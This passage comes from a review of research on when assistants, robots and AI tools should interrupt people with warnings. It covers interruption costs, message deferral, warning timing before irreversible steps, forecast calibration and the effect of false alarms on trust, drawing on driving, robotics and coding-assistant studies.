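| Filling in a form | 3% | 40% |

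Bailey and Konstan say that interruptions tended to disrupt harder tasks more, but their figures fit this only loosely, since reading was the second-hardest task and was slowed only a little. Adding and counting were the worst affected on both measures, probably because people were keeping a running total in their heads and lost it, whereas a reader can find the right line again. By this reasoning, a message in midstream would barely disrupt the canoeist, who only has to carry on paddling, but it could seriously disrupt a nurse who is counting out tablets.

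Two years earlier, Adamczyk and Bailey had looked for better and worse moments to interrupt a task in *If Not Now, When?*. Twenty-five people watched recordings of three computer tasks and marked where each step ended. The researchers predicted that the best time for a message was where most viewers had marked the end of a step, for instance just after correcting a spelling mistake, and that the worst was in the middle of a step. Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised news clips and searched the web. A full-screen news item appeared at the predicted best or worst moment, at a random one, or not at all.

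Timing made no significant difference to how long the tasks took or how soon people returned to them, though the software recorded the return only to the nearest second. But annoyance differed by 56% between the best and worst moments to interrupt. The paper describes this both as a fall from the worst and as a rise from the best, but a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% fall. People also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments, which is about the closest this experiment comes to measuring willingness to listen.

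The experiment supports avoiding the worst moments more than picking the best ones, because annoyance at the best moments wasn't significantly lower than at random ones. But in the news-clip task, an interruption at the worst moment covered the video while the narration continued, which would annoy people for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the task.

### Why the start is cheap and the brink is expensive

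Both experiments draw on an idea Miyata and Norman proposed in 1986. People use mental resources to keep track of a task while they work on it, and they release those resources when they finish, before starting the next task. A message that arrives between tasks therefore displaces less of what they are keeping track of, but it can still annoy them. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, people found a window that appeared between tasks more annoying after a hard task than after an easy one, and one participant wanted a break first.

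If the idea is right, a message usually disrupts a person less at the start of a task than just before an error. The canoeist on the riverbank hasn't begun anything a message could interrupt. The novice cook reaching for the microwave is in the middle of a movement and may also be keeping track of two pans.

But the windows in these experiments had nothing to do with the work, and people had to go back to exactly what they had been doing. After a correct warning, the person often shouldn't go back. A cook who hears that the egg will burst no longer needs to remember how long to heat it. The resumption times that Bailey and Konstan measured therefore apply best to false alarms and to correct warnings that change only a small part of what the person is doing.

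Relevant messages can even make work easier, as warnings did for the tangram players studied by Mokhtar and colleagues. Their participants who stacked blocks lost roughly six seconds per message, but they spent some of that time fixing blocks they would otherwise have left in the wrong place.

### Holding a message for a limited time

A message that can wait doesn't have to arrive in the middle of a step. With a method called bounded deferral, if someone is busy when an alert arrives, the computer holds it until they are free or a time limit runs out. This reduces disruption and delays the alert only for a limited time. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani reviewed experiments with the method in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005). Achloptas and Horvitz analyse the same kind of rule mathematically in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*.

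A simple calculation, which doesn't come from either paper, shows what the limit does. Suppose that breaks in the person's work come at random, one every $b$ minutes on average, and that the computer holds a message for at most $d$ minutes. The chance that a break comes in time is

$$1 - e^{-d/b},$$

and the average delay is $b$ times that. With a break every two minutes on average, a limit of one minute finds a break for only 39% of messages. A limit of four minutes finds one for 86% and delays the average message by about 1.7 minutes.

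A warning about a hazard can wait only as long as there is still time to say it and for the person to react before the point of no return. If the canoeist is twenty minutes above the landing place, her phone can wait for her to stop and rest, and speak anyway if she is about to reach the landing place. In the kitchen, the person reaches the one-way door in a few steps and probably won't pause on the way, so waiting gains almost nothing.

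### A robot that asks and a robot that helps

There is less research on interruptions by robots. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked 30 students to memorise ten words, walk across a room to one of four stations and write the words down. Each station needed a pen of a different colour, and a robot, controlled by a hidden operator, fetched the pens. On 15 of 16 trips, the robot asked the student a question, such as "What station are you going to?" The questions varied in wording, in the robot's distance from the student, and in whether they came at the beginning or middle of the trip.

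The questions hardly affected memory. People recalled 75.3% of the words on the trip without a question, 75.8% when the question came at the start and 75.2% when it came in the middle. Of 27 comparisons with the trip without a question, only one was significant, about as many as expected by chance. But people rated the robot significantly less helpful when it asked anything, usually by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from five metres away or asked the open question above.

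The timing of the question made no significant difference to memory or to how distracting people found it. This is weak evidence against the value of speaking at the start. All the early questions came from 1.2 metres away and the later ones from up to five metres away, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and distance. The trip without a question also always came first, when people were freshest.

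More importantly, the robot was asking for information, whereas a warning gives it. The robot brought the right pen whatever the person answered, so people had little reason to value the exchange. A robot that said "that pen has run out" might have got better ratings with the same five seconds of talk. Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close by, even if it may not need the answer, because it might otherwise have to ask from across the room. The same reasoning favours mentioning the oil at the door.

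*Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three rules for when a robot should act. Eighteen people arranged objects on a tray with a robot that could also move the objects. Under the first rule, the robot helped only when the person asked. Under the second, it helped when the person seemed to be falling behind. Under the third, which the researchers call proactive, it moved an object whenever it could do so without getting in the way.

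| | On request | When the person fell behind | Whenever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who liked it best | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| People who liked it least | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Teams with the proactive robot finished significantly faster than teams whose robot waited for requests. They were not clearly faster than teams whose robot stepped in when people fell behind, much like an assistant that waits for signs of trouble. Yet people strongly preferred the proactive robot to the one that stepped in, which some called lazy or hesitant. The robot that stepped in also did the least work, usually one or two moves per task compared with two or three for the proactive robot, so people may have disliked how little it helped more than when it helped.

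When people could choose, they had the robot do about half of the moves, the same share that the proactive robot took on. This suggests that they liked the proactive robot because it did what they would have asked for. However, this help was physical. A person can carry on while a robot moves a cup, but taking in a message about three obstacles requires some attention.

### AI assistants that offer help unasked

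Field studies of coding assistants give some idea of how boundaries work outside a laboratory. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional developers an assistant called ProAIDE for five days of their ordinary work. It suggested improvements to their code when they gave the AI a vague request, rejected one of its edits, or made a commit, which records a finished set of changes in a project's history. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that followed a commit and dismissed 62% of those that followed a rejected edit.

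These suggestions differed in content as well as timing. ProAIDE offered to review the developer's own work after a commit, but after a rejected edit it offered more help from the AI whose edit the developer had just turned down, which might be unwelcome at any time. Developers also took less time to interpret suggestions they hadn't requested (45 seconds) than answers they had requested (101 seconds), but they may have saved their own questions for harder problems.

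A commit also comes late, because the developer has already written the poor code. This does little harm when the developer can change the code and commit again. But to prevent an irreversible step, an assistant must speak up at the boundary before it.

Other systems use inactivity as a cue. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles for a payment that shrank as time passed and whenever an AI made moves for them. A third had no AI help, a third could get it by pressing a button, and a third set how many seconds they could be idle before the AI stepped in. The three groups made similar progress. People with the timer rated the AI as more helpful than people with the button did (5.0 versus 4.1 out of 7), but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people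 had used or how far they had got.

People usually used the button after a long pause, longer on average than 92% of their other pauses in the same puzzle. A long pause is therefore a reasonable sign that someone knows they are stuck, but a poor sign that they believe something false. The canoeist who thinks the channel is clear has no reason to pause, so a timer would not go off until she reached the closed gate.

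A pause can also mean that someone is thinking, and help offered then may come too soon. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, tested an assistant that watches the screen and listens as people think aloud. Sixteen people used it to explore a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force. One felt "pressure" when it responded while they were still forming a thought, and another felt it was a step ahead of them. A third wanted it to think further ahead. Even so, 13 of the 16 agreed that it generally stepped in at appropriate moments.

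Silence also caused problems in this study. Until they saw a log of the assistant's decisions, some people couldn't tell whether it had decided not to speak or was just slow. This matters more when there is a hazard ahead, since someone who knows an assistant is watching may take its silence to mean that all is well.

Letting people ignore a message is one way to make it less disruptive. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent a week using a text editor that could show a small tag beside the text after a pause, at the end of a sentence or when the writer selected some words. Clicking on the tag revealed a suggestion, and otherwise it faded after 15 seconds. Writers often ignored the tags to keep their flow, and they found help less intrusive in this form. But a message that is easy to ignore is a bad way to tell someone that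 they are about to do something they can't undo. A more forceful message is harder to miss but breaks the person's concentration, and it becomes easier to justify as they get closer to the irreversible step.

People may also take unsolicited help as a comment on their ability. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation, with help from ChatGPT or a colleague that they had either requested or received unasked. The workers then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and how willing they would be to accept the help.

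| | Threat, requested | Threat, unasked | Willingness, requested | Willingness, unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 6.24 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 5.43 | 4.91 |

Whether people had asked for help made more difference when it came from a colleague than from an AI, partly because they found an AI's help more threatening even when they had requested it. In a second experiment with 571 workers, an AI that asked permission first was no less threatening than one that sent a finished draft without asking. Asking "Would you like me to proceed?" may therefore do little to make an unwelcome offer less threatening.

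These are reactions to imagined help, and the effects of an AI's initiative were small. The scenario also involved a skill people take pride in. "There's oil on the floor by the right-hand oven" implies nothing about anyone's competence, because nobody is expected to know about a new spill. Telling the novice cook that eggs explode in microwaves is more like the presentation, and might sting a little. An assistant can probably correct beliefs about the current situation more freely than beliefs about how to do something.

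### One long message or several short ones

It is easy to work out whether one complete correction takes up more of the person's time than several later warnings. Suppose that hearing one fact takes $t$ seconds and that getting back to work after a message in mid-task takes another $s$. An early message with $N$ facts takes $Nt$ seconds, and $k$ later messages with one fact each take $k(t+s)$. The early message is quicker if

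$$\frac{N}{k} < 1 + \frac{s}{t}.$$

Hsu and colleagues allow 0.3 seconds per word, so a ten-word fact takes 3 seconds. If people need about 4 more seconds to resume their task after a warning, as in Bailey and Konstan's experiment, the early message takes less time when it contains fewer than 2.3 facts for each warning it replaces.

| | Early message | Later warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Canoeist in the right channel | 9 s | 7 s |
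| Canoeist in the left channel | 9 s | 14 s |
| Thirty hazards, one of which matters | 90 s | 7 s |

For the canoeist, the difference is a few seconds either way, which is little compared with an hour spent carrying a canoe. Thirty hazards would still add only a minute and a half, but the greater problem is that she would forget most of them.

The other costs don't all favour the same approach. Several later warnings could teach her to expect interruptions, and that expectation seems to have doubled the errors in Bailey and Konstan's experiment, though two warnings in an afternoon are very different from twelve in under an hour. But people supervising the simulated rover reported a lower workload when its explanation came in well-placed parts than when it came all at once. No experiment here gave people with false beliefs about their own task the same facts both as one early correction and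 as later warnings.

If the cost rule counted only time, the assistant should speak at almost any hint of danger. If a message takes ten seconds of the canoeist's time and a failed trip takes three hours, one failure is as bad as more than 1,000 messages. The last of the five costs could change this most, because someone who has muted the assistant won't hear the warning that matters. Researchers have also measured that cost the least. Harari and Amir asked about one imagined offer, and Kuo and colleagues followed developers for five days. Zhang and colleagues found that satisfaction rose over several writing sessions, but people could ignore the suggestions, and the study lasted only a week.

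## What options a late warning leaves

An assistant that holds back to avoid trying people's patience will often speak later, and a late warning can fail in two ways. The person may already have passed the point of no return, like someone who has gone through the one-way door in the kitchen, and then no wording can help. Or they may be so close to it that they can't hear the message, understand it and do something else in time, though a shorter message might still work.

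Warning someone late can also set them back without ruining the task. The canoeist, for example, loses an hour if she hears about the obstacles only once she is in the left channel.

### The latest useful moment to start speaking

For a message to help, the person has to be acting on it by the point of no return. If that point comes at time $t_N$, the latest useful moment to start speaking is

$$t_{\text{latest}} = t_N - (c + u + p + r),$$

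where $c$ is the time it takes to convey as much of the message as the person needs, $u$ the time to understand it, $p$ the time to make a new plan and $r$ the time to start carrying it out.

Suppose a commuter driving at 50 km/h is approaching a turning into a road where traffic has stopped, and won't be able to get out after taking it. The assistant could explain in ten words, "Traffic has stopped on the road you're about to take", or give a two-word command, "Go straight!" The table uses the 0.3 seconds per word that Hsu and colleagues assume. The other times are guesses.

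| | Ten-word explanation | Two-word command |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 3.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Understanding | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Choosing another route | 2.0 s | None |
| Reacting | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | 6.5 s | 2.1 s |
| Distance travelled | 90 m | 29 m |

Between 90 and 29 metres from the turning, only the command "Go straight!" is useful. But the commuter can only obey or ignore it, and obeying is a good idea only if the assistant has guessed correctly where they want to go. An explanation would let them pick their own detour, or turn anyway because they are only going to the first house.

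The assistant should also start earlier than the average times suggest, because about half of drivers will take longer than average. If the total time for the explanation is normally distributed with a mean of 6.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, the assistant has to start about 9 seconds, or 125 metres, before the turning for 95% of drivers to act in time.

Caglar and Sreedharan's cost rule looks one step ahead and treats a message as instantaneous, which is a problem because speaking takes time. A nine-word warning that there's oil by the right-hand oven takes 2.7 seconds. If the assistant starts as the person reaches the door, it will still be talking as they walk through, unless they stop to listen. The rule could look ahead by as many steps as the message takes, but the assistant would then have to decide on even weaker evidence about where the person is going.

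### Assistants that learn to allow for delay

Hsu and colleagues trained assistants on simulated people who each lacked some information. In a piloting task, the person lands a spacecraft among danger zones that only the assistant can see. In a driving task, three cars merge onto a motorway one after another, and the driver wrongly expects them to give way. In a cooking task, other people are using some of the work stations, but the cook doesn't find this out until they get close.

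The simulated person follows their own plan until they have heard enough words to know what to do. After a reaction delay, they follow the instruction for a while, then return to their plan. Hsu and colleagues measure time in words, so the usual delay of two steps is about 0.6 seconds.

At each step, the assistant decides whether to speak, what to speak about, how long the message should be and how early in the sentence the instruction should become clear. It then picks a matching sentence from a set that a language model wrote in advance. The model also estimated how much of the instruction a listener would understand after each word. The assistant can cut a message short or replace it if the situation changes. It learns by trial and error, with rewards for progress in the task and penalties for talking.

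Hsu and colleagues compared assistants that made different assumptions about delay. In the piloting task, they also tested a simple rule that triggered a warning whenever the spacecraft came within a set distance of a danger zone.

| Assistant | Piloting success rate | Driving success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warns at a set distance | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Assumes people hear and obey instantly | 0.22 | 0.28 |
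| Allows for speaking time only | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Allows for speaking and reaction time | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from allowing for speaking time. The further gain from allowing for reaction time was not statistically significant in either task. In the driving task, the assistant that expected the simulated driver to obey instantly sent 0.58 messages per time step, and the driver acted on only 4% of them. The assistant may have kept repeating itself because it saw no response.

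Even the best assistant did badly when the pilot reacted slowly. In the piloting task, success stayed at 94% or higher with a delay of up to two steps. With three steps, it fell to 11% for an assistant trained for exactly that delay, and to zero for assistants trained on a range of mostly shorter delays. Hsu and colleagues conclude that no choice of messages can fully make up for very slow reactions. But in this task a message could only tell the pilot what to do next. The assistant could not describe the danger zones before the descent, as a complete correction would, so the result shows the limits of instructions given during the descent, not of assistance in general.

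Longer messages helped little. An assistant that could say "Speed up for 5 seconds" did no better at piloting than one limited to short messages like "Speed up!" In the driving task, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the one limited to short messages. The situation often changed before the assistant could finish a long sentence.

In a harder version of the piloting task, the assistant that allowed for both delays began with short alerts, switched to longer messages once the spacecraft was descending more slowly, and stopped when the danger had passed. This pattern is sensible and a designer could copy it, but it is weaker evidence that people benefit from the longer messages, because Hsu and colleagues designed the simulation so that informative messages helped, and they measured how informative a message was by its length.

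A single sentence can follow the same pattern. In the cooking task, the assistant says "Go down, all stations occupied." The simulated cook starts moving after the first two words and uses the other three to correct their beliefs about the kitchen, so they can plan their next steps better.

No real people took part in these tests. The reaction times came from published research on drivers, but the language model's estimates of what people understand after each word are untested. A real driver might also want to know the reason for a warning before obeying it.

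### One second's difference before a crash

Experiments with drivers show how much a short delay can matter. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) tested 120 people in a moving driving simulator for *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*. Each person drove behind another car at 35 mph on a country road and at 55 mph on a motorway. At some point a recorded voice asked them to press a button near the mirror and count how often the number four appeared on a display. Pressing the button also made the car in front brake hard, and other traffic made it difficult to steer around.

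The warning was a tone with a picture of a collision. To decide when to give it, the system worked backwards from the crash, much as the assistant does from the turning. For a car that has already stopped, the warning distance in metres is roughly

$$R = \frac{V^2}{2d} + 1.5V + 2,$$

where $V$ is the driver's speed in metres per second and $d$ is how hard the system expects them to brake. The first term is the braking distance, the second allows 1.5 seconds for the driver to react, and the third is a safety margin. For a moving car that starts to brake, the system used a more complicated version.

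The early warning was timed for moderate braking, at 0.40 times the acceleration of gravity, and the late warning for hard braking, at 0.75 times. At 50 km/h, the formula places the early warning 47 metres from a stopped car and the late warning 36 metres from it. A car at that speed travels 42 metres in the time it takes to speak a ten-word sentence, so either warning leaves time for a tone but not for an explanation.

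| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of the warning, after the car ahead braked | 0.145 s | 1.34 s | None |
| Drives that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average impact speed, counting avoided collisions as zero | 0.88 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 4.74 m/s |
| Time until drivers released the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Time from first touching the brake to braking hardest | 1.91 s | 1.74 s | 1.42 s |

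Giving the warning 1.2 seconds sooner cut collisions by more than half, but even the late warning halved them compared with no warning.

That is surprising, because drivers with the late warning released the accelerator only 0.11 seconds sooner on average than drivers with none, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the warning seems to have helped a small group who would otherwise have noticed far too late. Lee and colleagues grouped the drives by how people responded. In the worst group, which had 34 drives, people took 3 seconds to release the accelerator, and 85% of the drives ended in a crash. Of these drives, 24 had no warning, 7 had a late one and 3 had an early one. Many other drivers had probably begun to react before the late warning sounded.

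The warnings helped only by getting people to react sooner, not by making them brake harder or move faster from one pedal to the other. Reacting sooner let them brake more gently, which also makes a crash from behind less likely. A tone with no words didn't cause the overbraking that Hsu and colleagues fear from a bare "Slow down!", perhaps because a driver who looks up can see why it sounded. But the canoeist can't see a closed gate round a bend in the river, and has only the assistant's word for it.

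Lee and colleagues also tested louder and quieter tones, and the volume made no consistent difference. A designer can't make up for a late warning just by making it sound more urgent.

Their drivers took 0.76 seconds on average to release the accelerator after a late warning and 1.14 seconds after an early one. Those times are between two and a half and four of the steps that Hsu and colleagues use, and their piloting assistant failed at three. The comparison is rough because one task was landing a simulated spacecraft and the other was driving, and these drivers were looking away from the road. Still, real people could easily be too slow for that assistant.

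Accurate warnings didn't always work. More than half of the 88 drives in the two groups that responded worst included a warning. Every warning in the experiment was genuine, so false alarms can't be the reason. Some drivers may not have understood the tone or may not have trusted it.

Experience reduced crashes proportionally more than the late warning did. People crashed on 38.3% of first drives but only 12.5% of second drives. By the second drive, they knew that the car in front might stop suddenly, and they spent more of their time looking at the road. This doesn't show that telling people beforehand would work as well as a near miss, but it suggests that what drivers expect when they set out can matter as much as a late warning tone.

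Crash warnings can also come too early. The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes research that measured when people brake if they leave it to the last moment. The researchers then timed the warning to come after most attentive drivers would have braked, but while there was still time to avoid a collision, so an attentive driver would rarely hear it. This works because most attentive drivers brake with time to spare. The assistant in the kitchen has no such margin, because it can't tell who needs the message until the person has gone through the door.

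### A robot that explains its failures in advance

Explaining a problem sooner gives people more time to fix it, and they may also prefer the earlier explanation. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that explained its own failures. They showed 186 people three videos each of a robot trying to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. The experimenter had emptied the screw bin, moved it while the robot was working, or put the tray out of reach.

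In one video, the robot tried, failed and said only that it couldn't complete its task. In another, it also said which action had failed, for example that it couldn't pick up a screw because it couldn't detect one. In the third, it checked its assumptions as it went, such as that there were screws in the bin, and explained the problem before attempting an action likely to fail.

| | Failure announced afterwards | Failed action explained afterwards | Cause explained beforehand |
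|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Explanation came at an appropriate time (out of 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| People who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

People liked the early explanation, but it differed in content as well as timing. Only the early version gave the underlying cause, so more people could identify it. Even the ratings of timing depended partly on content, since people thought the more detailed of the two late versions was better timed, though both came at the same moment. To separate the effects of timing and content, LeMasurier and colleagues would have needed a robot that failed first and then explained the cause.

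A robot can detect a failed grasp without identifying the cause, but to predict the failure it has to detect something that will cause it, such as an empty bin. An assistant that can warn someone early should therefore usually be able to explain the cause as well.

The participants couldn't refill the bin or move the tray, so their ratings are weak evidence of how useful extra time is. A colleague standing next to the robot could have fixed either problem before it attempted the task. Some participants didn't mind a delay because they assumed the robot was trying to solve the problem itself before asking for help.

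### When people have already made up their minds

A warning can also come too late when the person is still physically able to change course. An online shopper who has chosen a shop can leave with one click, but may not feel like starting again.

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, tested whether people would pay more to buy from shops that protect their personal data. Cranor describes the experiment in *Conducting Usable Security Studies*. The researchers gave 72 people in Pittsburgh a fixed sum for online purchases and let them keep the change, so participants paid for any extra privacy with their own money. The search results were set up so that shops with better privacy charged more. For one item, a shop with no privacy rating charged $14.45 and a shop with the top rating charged $15.14.

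Without privacy ratings, most people bought from the cheapest shop. When the search results showed the ratings, more paid extra for better privacy. The shops' policies were the same in both cases, but few people look for a privacy policy themselves.

In 2009 the group published a follow-up that varied whether people saw the rating before or after they reached a shop's website. To control the prices, they contacted 46 shops that sold batteries or sex toys and persuaded eight to adjust what they charged. The timing of the rating significantly affected the premium people would pay for privacy. Timing mattered less among people willing to look at several websites.

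Someone who compares several shops hasn't settled on one, so a rating on a shop's own page can still affect their choice. Someone who would have bought from the first shop they opened had largely decided by the time they clicked on it. An assistant that considers only what a person could still do would treat the decision as open until they press the payment button, which may be several minutes too late.

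The search results work well because people see the ratings while they are choosing. A rating can also come too early. *Noticeable Contextual Indicators* (2015), a guide for designers, warns that people have to decide without a rating's help if they see it before they face the decision, just as they do if they see it afterwards.

A firm belief can also make people ignore an option that is still open. In another experiment that Cranor describes, people bought paper clips from Amazon and then received a fake email about the order. The email linked to a fraudulent website, and some browsers showed a warning. Some people closed the browser, went back to the email and clicked on the link again, presumably because they still thought the email was genuine. Another participant reasoned that the site couldn't be that bad if the browser still let people continue. The warning came in time for people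 to protect their details, but it didn't correct their belief that the email was genuine.

### Holding back the irreversible step

An assistant that controls the irreversible step can give people more time by delaying it, which is easy to do in software. Cranor reports an experiment in which people who thought they were reviewing online games had to install a program to play one of them. The publisher's name was "Microsoft Corporation" for some and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Some versions of the installation window disabled the install button until the person had waited, moved the mouse across the publisher's name or typed it.

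More than 2,200 people saw one of the windows. The new windows reduced installations from the suspicious publisher without stopping people from installing the genuine software, though some versions slowed them down. The delay gave people time to understand the message, and typing the name also made them read it.

The same idea was less popular in everyday use. Cranor and her colleagues tested a short delay before people's Facebook posts appeared, so they could cancel any they might regret. The delay encouraged some of the 21 participants to stop and think, but others found it annoying. The researchers struggled to tell whether the delay had prevented any regrettable posts, because there were so few in three weeks.

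A delay is harder to arrange in the physical world. An assistant could lock the one-way door for five seconds, but it can't hold back a river or a car merging from the right. In a fast-moving situation, forcing the person to wait may even cause the failure.

### When waiting loses nothing

Waiting does little harm if the person can undo the error quickly and completely. How quick the remedy has to be depends on how many people make the error. Suppose an early message takes everyone $a$ seconds. A message after the error takes $b$ seconds, including the time to get back to work, and undoing the error takes another $z$. If a proportion $P$ of people make the error, waiting saves time on average when

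$$P(b+z) < a, \quad\text{or}\quad z < \frac{a}{P} - b.$$

This comparison uses the same figures as for the canoeist, 3 seconds for the early message and 7 for the later one. If 5% of people would make the error, waiting saves time as long as undoing the error takes less than 53 seconds. If 30% would, undoing it must take less than 3 seconds. Above 43%, the early message is quicker even if undoing the error takes no time.

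A wrong block on top of a stack and a misplaced tangram piece pass the test when errors are fairly rare. An egg that explodes in the microwave doesn't, because cleaning up takes several minutes. Bob's slip with the secret fails at any error rate.

The person or the assistant also has to notice the error promptly. Removing one wrong block takes a couple of seconds, but if five more blocks are on top of it by the time anyone notices, the person has to take those off first and put them back afterwards.

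## How well an assistant can predict that a person will fail

An assistant's forecast usually gets more accurate as a task goes on, because it learns more about the person's plan from each action. But each action also leaves the person fewer options, and how much this matters depends on the task. The canoeist's assistant can wait for the evidence and still help, but in the kitchen the evidence comes only when the person takes a step they can't undo. Better software won't predict that mistake any earlier unless it has other information, such as which oven the person usually uses.

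An early warning can also turn out to be wrong because the hazard goes away. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* describes this risk for drivers. For example, an ambulance some way behind a car may turn off before it catches up, and the driver then remembers being warned about an ambulance that never arrived.

### Calibration and the moment to speak

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. When a calibrated assistant puts the chance of failure at 30%, the person fails about 30% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 5% of people fail, an assistant that always predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish people who are likely to fail from those who aren't. Still, an assistant that speaks when its estimate crosses a threshold needs good calibration, because otherwise it will speak at the wrong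 moment.

Suppose that 5% of people start out with a plan that will fail, and that each step someone takes towards the hazard doubles the odds that their plan will fail. The assistant speaks once it thinks failure is more likely than not. An overconfident assistant quadruples its estimate of the odds at each step, while an underconfident one multiplies it by only 1.4.

| Assistant | Speaks after step | True chance of failure by then |
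|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 3 | 30% |
| Calibrated | 5 | 63% |
| Underconfident | 9 | 96% |

If a person can no longer recover after the sixth step, the underconfident assistant always warns too late. The overconfident assistant warns in time, but seven in ten of its warnings go to people who would have succeeded anyway.

Overconfidence can also keep an assistant quiet. Suppose a failure would be so harmful that the assistant should speak whenever the risk is above 1%. The risk starts at 5%, and the person's first two steps lead away from the hazard, each halving the odds of failure. The true risk is now 1.3%, so the assistant should still speak. An overconfident assistant divides the odds by four at each step, estimates the risk at 0.3% and stays silent.

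The goal-recognition method that Caglar and Sreedharan use makes such an assumption, namely that people prefer short plans. The assistant will be overconfident with someone who wanders more than the method assumes.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

When failures are rare, a detector can catch most of them (high recall) even though most of its warnings are wrong (low precision). Suppose 50 of 1,000 people would fail a task, and a detector catches 90% of those failures but wrongly warns 10% of the others. It would give 45 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so about 68% of its warnings would be wrong.

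| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not warned | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or 32%, are right. In general, if $b$ is the proportion of people who would fail, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the precision is

$$\frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)f}.$$

With the same detector, precision rises to 79% if 30% of people would fail and drops to 8% if only 1% would.

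Precision of 32% may be good enough. The detector sends 140 messages to prevent at most 45 failures, so it is worth using if a failure is worse than receiving about three messages and people don't start ignoring the messages.

The false-alarm rate in this example covers the whole task, but many systems check for mistakes every few seconds. If a system checks every five seconds for a minute and has a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, 72% of people who make no mistakes will get at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. To keep that share at 10%, the chance per check has to be below 1%.

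### What false alarms do to people

Designers of safety equipment often set alarm thresholds very low so that the equipment misses as few dangers as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the likely result is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or not at all after many false alarms.

An assistant's mistakes can reduce two kinds of trust. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Logically, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers only reliance. With the detector above, 32% of warnings are right but silence is right 99.4% of the time, so a sensible person would check the warnings and trust the silence.

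Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the students had to press a key. One group had no help, and the other three had a spoken alert. One group's alert was perfect. Another's caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

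| | No alert | Perfect alert | Alert with false alarms | Alert with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond to a correct alert | None given | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students did worse at watching the gauge with the false alarms than with no alert. Even when the alert was right, they took 1.3 seconds longer to respond than students with a perfect alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. In Lee and colleagues' driving simulator study, a delay of about that length more than doubled the share of drives that ended in a collision.

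The false alarms also reduced reliance. This alert never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until it sounded, but they controlled the joystick worse than students with a perfect alert, even in trials where their alert stayed silent. Misses reduced only reliance, and students whose alert missed failures responded immediately on the rare occasions when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The extra alerts may also have distracted the students.

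Each group had only about eight students, so the exact figures are uncertain. The error rates were also extreme, although 56% of the alerts in the false-alarm group were right, compared with 32% in the example. And the students could check each alert against the gauge, whereas a canoeist who doubts her assistant has to decide without being able to check.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that false alarms do similar damage in real work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patients' sensors. Thirty studies reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off.

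False alarms don't always make drivers less likely to comply with warnings. In the experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, false alarms seemed to reduce compliance, but people ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed something. A designer therefore can't assume that cutting false alarms will be enough to make people listen.

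### Spotting mistakes on video

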